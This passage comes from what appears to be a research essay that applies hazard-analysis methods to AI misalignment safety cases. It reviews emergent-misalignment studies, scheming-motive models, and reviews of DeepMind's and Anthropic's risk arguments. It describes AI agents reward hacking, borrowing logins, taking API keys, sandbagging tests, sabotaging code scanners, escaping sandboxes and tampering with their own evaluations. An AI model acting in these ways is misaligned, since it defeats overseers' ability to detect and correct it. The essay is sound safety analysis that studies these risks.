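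They also tried the framework on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in suspects' chats. They found it straightforward to apply, and many of the table's rows were relevant. But an invented agency has no record of real incidents, so nobody could check whether the analysis had missed anything.

### Whether experience with people carries over

Barrett and colleagues chose STPA partly because of a resemblance between AI models and people. Their reasons suggest a more general argument:

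1. An analyst can use STPA to find harmful behaviour when no part has failed.
2. Analysts already use it on systems that include people, whose reasoning they cannot inspect and who sometimes deceive.
3. AI models are opaque and may deceive in much the same way.
4. So STPA should also suit the dispositions of AI models.

Premise 1 is true, but it gives STPA an advantage only over FMEA, because a fault tree can also contain conditions that are not failures. Premise 2 is also true, since control structures routinely include pilots and managers. In support of premise 3, Barrett and colleagues observe that people and AI models are both "grown" rather than built. They add that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands that is collectively far more intelligent than any one person. They accept that AI may differ in its speed and in how widely it could deceive.

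The step from these premises to the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because STPA contains no theory of human motives. Analysts manage without one because they are people themselves and have a fair idea of why a tired pilot might skip a check or a manager might put off a shutdown.

Barrett and colleagues' analysis illustrates the difference. They list specific reasons why human controllers might be unwilling to switch an AI off: lost revenue, disruption to services that depend on it, resistance from powerful investors, and decision-makers who have staked their reputations on the project. An auditor could investigate each of these. For an AI that pursues unintended goals, they say that it obeys commands only if these support its goals or do not interfere with them. This entry usefully warns that past obedience proves little, but it does not specify the goals, so an analyst who needs to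 know them is not much better off than with the FMEA entry for the whole agent.

FRAM gives another reason to doubt that AI agents resemble people. It assumes good faith, which a scheming model would violate. STPA is less exposed to this problem because the analyst considers the worst case throughout and does not assume good faith. But Carlucci and colleagues also had to override FRAM's assumption that technology varies little in how it performs, and they suggest extending the method to cover things that are neither human nor traditional technology. If AI agents need their own category in FRAM, experience with people may be a poor guide to them in STPA too.

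A defender of STPA could reply that the motive does not matter. STPA-Sec, the security version that Young and Leveson proposed in 2013, is based on this principle. The analyst follows the same steps as in STPA and considers deliberate acts only at the end, when writing loss scenarios. Suppose an air-defence crew fires on a friendly aircraft because they believe it is hostile. The aircraft's identification signal may have failed, or an enemy may have interfered with it. In either case the same false belief led to the same unsafe command, and a second way to identify aircraft would have helped. According to this view, security analysts should spend less time guessing who might attack a system and more time removing weaknesses that any attack or accident could turn into a loss.

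This is a good reply for some safeguards. If every employee login requires a physical key, the coding agent cannot use an employee's login, whether it is scheming or merely too keen to finish. The developer can add that safeguard without knowing anything about the agent's goals, and it strengthens subclaim C. It does not strengthen subclaims A and B, which are about the agent's goals and about tests that would reveal them. The developer also cannot remove every weakness. An agent with permission to change the company's code can plant a bug in it, and whether it would do so depends on its disposition.

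The last step of STPA-Sec also relies on knowledge of attackers. The Carnegie Mellon University team behind the drone war game lists three kinds of attack on AI models: malicious prompts, visual patterns that make a model misclassify what it sees, and poisoned training data. Outsiders do all of these for human reasons, which a human red team can imagine fairly easily. To imagine the aims of a misaligned model, the red team would need some idea of what training produces.

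### A disposition that few people predicted

Training can have surprising results, and emergent misalignment is the best-known example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery as an accident. An analyst who had drawn the training loop for that experiment would probably have written only that the model would learn to write insecure code.

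Later experiments show how such a disposition can fail to show up in the feedback. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On the standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when they added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure-code examples. They also trained models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 good examples to correct the damage. Those models could also pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of code.

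A more everyday version trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

In STPA's terms, the developer in the second coding experiment has seen a problem, taken a reasonable corrective action and received accurate test results. The developer's process model is still wrong, because the correction has removed the misbehaviour from the situations the tests cover but left some of it elsewhere. This can happen even if the AI model does not recognise that it is being tested. Dubiński and colleagues add that such corrections often lower the rate of misbehaviour even when the triggers are present, so a developer should not give them up.

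Emergent misalignment is less regular than the early results suggested. Nadaf cites a replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mostly the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length largely explain why a few aligned examples seemed to cure it almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. This irregularity is a bigger problem for the analyst than the phenomenon itself, because whether a disposition appears, and in what form, can depend on details of the data that nobody would think to write down.

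Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable all the same. They took models that had not yet had any bad fine-tuning and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the bad training data:

distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

Here a is the model's activations for the test prompt, c is its average activations for the training prompts, and cos is 1 when the two point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, the models gave more malicious answers to test prompts nearer to the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Li and colleagues averaged prompts in small groups and chose the best-performing layer of each network, which makes the correlation look stronger, although they saw the pattern in many layers. In *What Shapes Emergent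 Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could use activations from before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores afterwards.

A developer who suspected some of the training data could use this to decide which situations to test first. However, Li and colleagues predicted where one kind of misbehaviour, malice, would be worst, and they used datasets they already knew were harmful. The coding agent's data contained nothing so obviously wrong.

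### Working out which motives training favours

Another approach is to start from the training process and work out which motives it would favour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a model's behaviour as the product of many tendencies that compete for influence. Training strengthens the tendencies whose behaviour it rewards, so we should expect the finished model to have those that did most to cause their own selection.

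To apply this, the analyst draws a diagram of causes and effects. In a coding agent, an action affects how many test cases the code passes and how a grading model rates it. These determine the reward, and the reward determines how much influence a tendency will have after release. That influence has consequences of its own, such as power over the long run. The analyst then picks a possible motive, finds its place in the diagram, and works out how far pursuing it would lead to its own selection. Three kinds of motive come out on top:

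- **Fitness-seekers** want the reward itself, or something close to it, such as influence after release.
- **Schemers** want something that influence after release would bring them, so they behave well in training as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower motives, each active in certain situations, that together earn a high reward.

An invented example shows why training may not produce the intended motive. Suppose the coding agent trains on 100 jobs worth one mark each. It can finish 95 of them by permitted means and the other five only with someone else's login, and the grader checks only whether the job is done. An agent that wants to finish jobs by permitted means earns 95 marks. An agent earns all 100 if it wants to finish jobs by any means, wants marks for their own sake, or is playing along until it has more power. Training favours these three motives over the intended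 one, and their equal scores give no reason to expect one of the three rather than another.

This does more to fill the slot than anything in STPA. An analyst can work out from the design of the training, before anything has gone wrong, which other motives would score at least as well as the intended one. Here, that question leads directly to the branch the developer missed. The analyst still has to notice that some jobs reward forbidden means, but that is a fact about the jobs and the grader, and it is much easier to look for than an unknown tendency in the weights.

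To choose between motives that score equally well, Mallen and Shlegeris add what they call implicit priors. These work roughly like starting odds in Bayesian reasoning:

probability of a motive ∝ prior × strength of selection

A motive starts out more likely if the network can represent it simply, or if it resembles behaviour the model learned from text before any rewards. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to reason about how good behaviour now will serve a distant goal, and training may favour models that skip this step. Mallen and Shlegeris don't quantify these considerations, several of which conflict.

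The developer's tests also affect which motives survive. In an "honest test", the developer credibly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward accepts and so reveals its motive, but a schemer has a reason to refuse because it wants to be released. A developer who discards every model that fails and retrains until one passes could therefore end up with a competent schemer. This is a loss scenario for subclaim B that the analyst can identify without a past incident.

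The approach is less help with dispositions that nobody has thought of. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motive is broad enough to describe any behaviour, so the kludge category can hold almost anything, like the "other" nodes in ASI-PATH. Selection also explains emergent misalignment poorly. Nobody rewarded the language model for praising Nazis. It picked up that tendency from training on insecure code, so an analyst would have to attribute the tendency to the priors, which are the vaguest part of the behavioral selection model. The follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the selection model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, and that such reflection might be their main cause.

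### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

Side effects such as emergent misalignment may be easier to predict from experience than from first principles. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a failure mode such as deception or flattery. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. The researchers established the answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode.

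Leading language models forecast poorly when the researchers simply asked them to. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on the main measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case that went wrong than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

A more structured forecaster scored 0.80. It uses an AI auditor, which reads through the dataset and writes a report, from which a second step estimates how coherently the data push a model towards the failure mode (γ). The highest such estimate for any of the failure modes serves as a measure of how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour in general (B). A formula combines these with how often the failure mode has appeared in other fine-tuned models (α) and how often the target model already showed it (b):

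log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

The researchers set the weights w using 12 weaker models, then tested the forecaster on five stronger ones and on datasets it had not seen. This test is realistic because a developer would also have to predict a new model's behaviour from older ones. On a set of cases where half had gone wrong, the forecaster classified 69.7% correctly.

That is clearly better than guessing, but not enough to support a safety case. Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real set of training conversations. The models they then trained did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer, open-ended conversations.

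The formula relies almost entirely on B, which is the same for every failure mode. The forecaster's success is therefore better evidence that an AI can predict whether a dataset will cause trouble than that it can predict what the trouble will be. An analyst with an empty slot needs to know what the trouble will be.

The coding agent was also trained differently from anything in the test. It learned to finish jobs from rewards, whereas Chen and colleagues used sets of 1,000 examples for a model to imitate. To forecast that the agent would borrow a login, someone would have to name "uses other people's logins" as a failure mode and write questions about it, and anyone who could do that would already have found the missing branch.

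Chen and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could use B to predict whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, including kinds nobody has named. They propose testing this by withholding some failure modes while training the forecaster and checking whether it still flags the data that causes them. A developer with a working forecaster could hold back dangerous data without knowing what the agent would have learned from it, but could not yet write the loss scenario.

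## An outside search for routes missed by a scheming safety case

Nobody appears to have applied FMEA, a fault tree or a full STPA to a developer's published argument about misalignment in its own model. The closest thing is an April 2026 review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six outsiders spent three months looking for flaws in Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and part of their work was searching for routes to harm that were missing from the argument. They found several, but some involve no misaligned behaviour, so those are not missing routes to misalignment.

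### Stealth and situational awareness

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the argument in May 2025. Its top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They did not try to show that the model's goals were good, which is harder. Instead, they argued that it lacked the abilities it would need to act on bad ones. Two abilities matter: stealth, which is skill at getting round oversight, and situational awareness, which here means working out and using details of its own deployment. The argument runs:

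1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

DeepMind supported the stealth half of premise 1 by comparing the model with its own employees. It argued that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled ones. For the other half, DeepMind cited what it called expert consensus.

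Premise 2 rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, the model handles customer-support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules. It is checked only occasionally, so it scores best if it works out how to exploit this. In the awareness test, the model can finish its task only by noticing and changing a setting that limits the length of its output.

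Premise 1 is the warrant for treating tests of two abilities as enough. In a fault tree it would be an AND gate. If some route needs only awareness, a model with awareness but no stealth would satisfy premise 2 and could still take that route. The reviewers therefore recommend arguing that the model lacks both abilities, which would rule out routes that need only one of them. A route that needs neither would still be a missing branch, because neither set of tests could rule it out.

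### Four person-months of review

Each reviewer worked about one day a week, and the work took about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and challenging safety arguments. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. In this framework, a "defeater" is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. Bloomfield was on the team, so the review was not an independent trial of the framework.

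The reviewers first studied the framework, then each read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts. After that the work became more structured:

- They compared the top claim with the argument and evidence under it.
- They drew a model of the system with 11 components, including the agent's memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who can intervene. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself.
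- They brainstormed routes to severe harm as a group and worked out four in detail.
- They looked for counter-examples to premise 1 and checked the sources that DeepMind had cited for it.
- They wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case has not justified its conclusion, and it need not show that harm will occur.

The system model resembles STPA's control structure, and the reviewers cite Leveson and Thomas on such models. But the reviewers did not list unsafe control actions or derive loss scenarios from them.

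They also had little contact with DeepMind, unlike METR when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They judged it as a deployment case, which is harsh if it was research. For example, the lack of a hazard log would be a serious gap in a deployment case but normal in a research paper.

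### What the first reading had already found

The structured steps took most of the time, so it matters how much the reviewers found through them that they would have missed in a careful reading. The reviewers say that many of their later concerns were "immediately evident" at the first reading, at least once they pooled their notes, and that the more experienced members noticed more. But they had studied the framework the week before, so their first reading does not show what people would find without it. There was also no control group, such as a second team that spent four person-months on the same paper without the framework.

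A step-by-step check of the argument's logic produced 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Five of the new ones concern how harm could come about. For example, a model with poor awareness could still do harm if its instructions happened to contain the information it needed. The other five concern weak evidence. Some of the new defeaters may already have been in the reviewers' first notes, which the reviewers did not publish in full.

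The detailed checking probably added some findings. When the reviewers sorted the awareness tests by type, they found that nine of the eleven measure much the same thing: whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. These tests resemble the borrowed login case, but DeepMind used them to measure ability, so it counted a model that changed the file as more aware. A developer could adapt them to measure a disposition by telling the model not to change the file.

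Checking DeepMind's citations also turned up a candidate for a missing branch, without any hazard analysis. One paper that DeepMind cited to show that severe harm requires situational awareness also describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits its training but produces unintended behaviour elsewhere. Neither failure requires situational awareness. The coding agent that writes expected answers into its code is an example of reward hacking.

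At the end of the project, the reviewers reread their first notes and found four significant points that they had not developed. One was that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. Another was that the safety case addresses only whether the model can scheme, not whether it tends to. The team had therefore made little progress on the model's dispositions in six weeks of structured work.

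### Four routes to severe harm

DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers took it to mean a single incident that costs over $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. In the first two of their four pathways, listed below, something weakens the company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. In the other two, a model does the harm directly. The judgements about the argument in the last column are not the reviewers' own.

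| Pathway | Stealth needed? | Awareness needed? | Missing branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model deliberately weakens safeguards | Generally not | Probably | No: DeepMind had considered sabotage of code and research |
| Staff rely on the model until they no longer understand its work | No | No | No: the model may be fully aligned |
| A misaligned model causes severe harm on its own | Less than DeepMind assumed | Less than DeepMind assumed | No: the route was known, but the thresholds may be too high |
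| An employee's mistake gives the model an opening | Helpful, not necessary | Helpful, not necessary | Sometimes: it depends on why the model does harm |

In an example of the first pathway, a model that helps to maintain a tool for scanning code for flaws makes the tool skip certain files. Months later, a more capable model exploits the blind spot. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues had already listed influencing successor models and sabotaging safety research among their threats. The reviewers added detail with a table of 12 systems and how each could fail. The table looks much like part of an FMEA, and an engineer could use it to check the systems one by one.

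Their claim that this pathway generally needs no stealth is disputable. They argue that a model could produce so many flaws so quickly that people could not reliably monitor them. But a model that gets flaws past reviewers has still evaded oversight, which is roughly what stealth means. A better claim would be that the model would not need the stealth of the most capable humans. A model that lacked situational awareness would probably be unable to take this route anyway, so DeepMind's conclusion could still hold even if premise 1 is wrong about stealth.

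The clearest missing branch comes from the last row. A safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off, but leaves it with a powerful account and an open internet connection. The agent collects passwords and sensitive code, sends some passwords to an outside location and gains a lasting foothold there. This requires hacking skill and long-term planning, but not stealth or awareness. The reviewers described this scenario months before Anthropic published its account of the Mythos 5 break-in.

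That is impressive for a brainstorm, but the scenario does not explain why the agent would send anything outside. The conditions the reviewers list for this pathway, such as excessive permissions and skipped approval steps, are mostly staff mistakes. As in the studies of deployment, the model's disposition gets little attention.

The Mythos 5 break-in raises another doubt about premise 1. DeepMind's argument treats a lack of situational awareness as a protection, but Mythos 5 did damage partly because it misread its surroundings, and it concealed nothing. The damage was far below the reviewers' threshold, so the incident shows that misaligned behaviour can do harm without stealth, but not that the harm could be severe.

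The reviewers' other two examples of employee mistakes look more like ordinary errors. In one, a coding assistant changes some settings, a reviewer approves the change, and Google's cloud service goes down. In the other, a security tool writes a patch with a hidden weakness that outsiders exploit. Both models may have been trying to do what their developers wanted, so neither example is a missing branch in an alignment argument.

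It is less clear whether such errors fall outside DeepMind's top claim. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was aligned. Read that way, the claim would be refuted by an ordinary error that caused severe harm. The narrower reading fits the rest of DeepMind's paper better and would make such an error irrelevant to the claim.

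Two more possibilities appear only briefly in an appendix. Training with rewards might give a model a tendency to preserve itself or acquire resources, and many copies of a model, each with limited access, might together have almost the access of a network administrator. The first is the kind of disposition that DeepMind's argument leaves out, but the reviewers recommend only that a safety case address it or declare it out of scope.

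### Accidents as counter-examples

DeepMind's comparison with its staff relies on the claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". The reviewers respond by citing two accidents that required no skill at concealment. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

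Knight Capital lost less than the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so CrowdStrike is the only counterexample left. That accident refutes DeepMind's claim as worded, but it is weaker evidence about misaligned models. It shows that a single change can pass ordinary controls and do enormous damage, and a misaligned model with the same access could make such a change on purpose. However, companies release a huge number of updates and very few cause a disaster. If checks stop most harmful changes, a model without stealth would need luck to get one through. The accident therefore suggests that top human-level stealth is too high a threshold for some deployments, but it doesn't show how much lower the threshold should be.

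The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader ran up enormous losses on unauthorised trades. This case is more relevant because the trader acted deliberately. But the trader also hid the trades, so the case supports lowering the threshold for stealth rather than removing it.

One of the three counter-cases gives a better argument against comparing models with staff. A model can work much faster than an employee, and its many copies may all fail in the same way. It may also produce more work than people can check. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. DeepMind acknowledged several of these differences in its paper but did not show that its conclusion holds despite them.

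The other two counter-cases are mainly about the quality of the evidence. One is that the tests cannot show that a model lacks an ability, since it might underperform deliberately. The other is that testing a model is not enough without assurance about the company and its processes. This second counter-case includes a possible route, in which a model already in use inside the company tampers with the software that tests it.

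### Google's approach since 2025

DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Google has changed its approach since the original argument, but some changes came before the review, and nothing suggests that the review prompted the others.

By November 2025, Google had narrowed the claim to three threats. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it said that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. Google called the approach exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

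Even so, the argument affected how Google judged a known disposition. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google concluded that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That reasoning depends on premise 1, so a route that needs neither ability would undermine it.

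Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, sets a level of stealth and situational awareness above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise". Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from models above that level, and may consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities it would need. The framework could therefore miss an agent that does harm openly and clumsily.

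Other tests measure the models' tendencies directly. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated auditor was set up for red-teaming. The models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test, and usually behaved better when they did. The configuration-file tests do not measure this form of situational awareness.

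Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes an alignment assessment covering "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". A model can do all of these without stealth, and the borrowed login would be a clear case of overreach.

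## Hazard analysis compared with informal lists of misalignment threats

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found many of their routes by careful reading and brainstorming, and alignment researchers usually list threats in a similar way. They collect published arguments, look at what models have done in tests, discuss what else could go wrong, and sort the results under headings. This process doesn't require them to fill in a row for every part, as FMEA does, or to consider four ways each command could be unsafe, as STPA does. Anthropic's published case that its models pose little risk of sabotage is built around such a list, so it matters how complete these lists are.

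### A grid of published arguments

An early attempt to put the lists in order came from a group at DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying AI X-risk*, started from a review of the best-known accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They sorted these threat models by technical cause and by the path from that cause to the catastrophe. There were two causes:

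- **Specification gaming:** Developers gave bad feedback on the training data itself. Feedback is good only if it rewards exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would have done.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** In situations unlike its training, the model still acts competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended.

There were also two paths to harm, either through a misaligned system seeking power or through complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

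Five of the threat models fell into the same cell, with both causes leading to power-seeking. The cells that combined goal misgeneralisation with interacting systems contained only question marks, and Kenton and colleagues said they would like to see threat models that filled them. Looking for empty cells tests coverage, much like checking which of Thomas's templates are still empty, but an analyst cannot use it to find a missing row or column. The group took the rows and columns from the most popular writings and left out catastrophes that come mainly from people's poor decisions about how to use AI.

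Placing a behaviour in the grid can also require facts that nobody has. The cause is specification gaming if training ever gave the coding agent full marks for a repair made with a borrowed login, and goal misgeneralisation if it never did. One such case in a huge number of examples is enough to make the cause specification gaming, even if it made no difference, a drawback that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's recklessness to a single root cause, so nobody could confidently put the break-in under either heading.

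The group then looked for a threat model that all its members found plausible. They assumed that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how this had most likely happened. In their answer, a model trained with human feedback acquires an unintended goal, seeks power to achieve it, and deceives its developers. Focusing on the most likely story is a sensible way to choose research projects, but a poor way to look for missing routes, because it discards the less likely ones.

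The accompanying *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) is more useful to an analyst. It covers Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which multiplies the probabilities of six claims to get a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. The review calls this a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the claims are false. Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for this, which explicitly allows for missing branches, although the size of the allowance is a guess.

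In another entry, the researcher Richard Ngo argues that the goals most likely to carry over to new situations are those that training rewarded in many different environments. These include values that developers want, such as honesty, but also cheats that work almost everywhere, such as sounding persuasive, and useful strategies, such as gaining resources. Like the behavioral selection model, this reasoning would lead an analyst to expect the coding agent to have a strong drive to finish, since every job in its training rewards finishing.

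### Four areas grouped by remedy

Three years later, DeepMind researchers published a broader division. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, grouped the ways AI could severely harm humanity by the kind of remedy each needs:

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
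| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems acting together, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture |

Shah and colleagues offer no way to test whether their four areas cover all the risks. They write that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and their paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely.

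A behaviour that an analyst classifies as a mistake drops out of the analysis, and the Mythos 5 break-in is hard to classify. The model had judged its surroundings to be simulated, so in one sense it did not know that it was doing harm. But Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs, and the break-in took many steps. They also use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned "instinctive" bias and cases where training has taught the model to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. Under these definitions the break-in counts as misalignment, as Anthropic also concluded. A reader who took "knowingly" in its everyday sense could easily have disagreed.

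Even the broadest of these divisions is open to dispute. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo observed that the other speakers disagreed about whether there are three or four types of AI risk, though all included misuse and misalignment. Ngo then proposed abandoning the distinction between those two.

### The pathways in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's lists are narrower and more detailed, and they support a conclusion about particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, concludes that the risk of catastrophe through the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible". It considers eight pathways, each ending in an outcome that would make a later catastrophe more likely, such as a hidden weakness in Anthropic's code that a future model could exploit. For each pathway, Anthropic rates how often the model would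 have to misbehave, how difficult the hardest single action would be, and how much each safeguard helps.

The list has changed several times. A pilot report in 2025 had nine pathways, including leaks that sabotage the developer, which the February list omits. The April update on Mythos Preview had six. By August there were eight again, the same as in February. The definition of the threat has changed too. In February it included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but in April Anthropic excluded honest mistakes. Someone searching these reports for missing branches would first have to choose which version of the top claim to search under.

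Anthropic calls the eight pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance against catastrophic risk as a whole. It claims that the eight, together with other pathways that have similar risk factors and that similar safeguards would address, cover the vast majority of the risk. It does not argue that the list is complete, and it acknowledges that nobody understands these risks deeply.

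Without a complete list, it is reasonable to argue that the same safeguards would also stop unlisted pathways, since a safeguard meant for one pathway may also work on another. But the claim is difficult to test, because somebody has to describe a pathway to show that the safeguards would stop it, and describing it adds it to the list.

Anthropic's own ratings provide a partial test that the company does not carry out. Seven of the eight pathways have a definite rating for both frequency and complexity, and they can be arranged as follows:

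| How often the model must misbehave | Low complexity | Moderate complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | Poor work on safety research | Influencing government decisions | – |
| Moderate frequency | – | Poisoning later models' training data | Running an unauthorised copy inside Anthropic |
| Low frequency | – | – | Targeted sabotage of safety research; backdoors in code; escape to outside computers |

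The eighth, sabotage of research at other AI developers, has a rating of "varied".

The most worrying empty cell is the one for harm that takes only a few simple actions. Anthropic's general argument is that a model that misbehaves often will probably be caught, and that one attempting something complicated will probably slip up. Neither consideration applies to a rare and simple act. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged in its pilot report that its evidence gave less reassurance about harm from one-off actions. The CrowdStrike update was a single change that caused widespread outages, though no AI made it. Anthropic may think that no single simple act by its models could lead to catastrophe. The empty cell does not disprove this, but it gives an analyst a specific gap to investigate.

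The August report made a stronger claim. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of that report, Anthropic now divides the total:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but does harm by some other route. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that somebody deliberately introduced. Together the three cover all misalignment risk by definition, like the branches of a fault tree split by a yes-or-no question, and listing uncovered risk separately at least makes the gap visible. Anthropic claims that uncovered risk is low because its threat modelling is sufficient. The summary calls this argument unsatisfying because it amounts to having tried hard to think of pathways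 and come up with these eight.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic prepared for the eight pathways, so its success in dealing with them is little evidence of how it would cope with something unexpected. Machine learning researchers address the same problem by measuring a model's accuracy on a held-out test set, which contains examples the model did not see in training. A comparable test of Anthropic's safeguards would use routes that their designers had never seen. The objection is weaker for general safeguards such as monitoring, which Anthropic did not build for these eight pathways alone.

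Mowshowitz also thinks the list focuses too much on deliberate villainy. Much of the damage in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, including corruption of a training pipeline, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Mowshowitz relays an example from the researcher Nate Soares in which a model that is not itself misaligned carelessly creates misaligned agents. That route is easy to understand, but it matches none of the eight pathways.

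### What METR's reviews tested

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that showing low risk on the nine pathways would indicate low risk overall. It accepted the same of the eight pathways in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Both judgements can be right if leaks added little risk. But the 2026 judgement on coverage is one row of a table, with no discussion, while METR devotes several pages to evidence about the model. METR was also commenting on a list it had been given. The drone war game showed that two teams that make their lists separately can differ much more than this.

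METR's closer reading did find gaps, though not in the list of pathways:

- Anthropic had argued mainly that reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses rewards, would not produce dangerous goals. METR replied that such goals could also come from earlier stages of training.
- Anthropic had considered a harmful idea spreading among copies of the model inside the company. METR pointed out that it could spread among copies outside and then reach the inside.
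- A message that makes one copy misbehave might also affect the copies that act as monitors.

Engineers would call the last of these a common-cause failure, and METR found it without drawing a fault tree. METR dropped the first two objections after Anthropic revised its report, so the review also improved the argument. The process took about three weeks, and METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

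METR also listed known misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, including a tendency to acquire API keys, which work like passwords for programs. Anthropic told METR that the tendency had no clear source. Taking keys is very similar to borrowing a login, so the route missing from the coding agent's safety argument was on record by March 2026, as an observation in an appendix. METR took such examples as a sign that other misbehaviour might remain undetected, some of it possibly more severe.

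Its clearest discovery of a missing scenario concerned a different risk, from automated research. METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion about this risk, partly because the argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely. Showing that full automation is far off does not rule this out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also describes this possibility.

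### Four points of comparison

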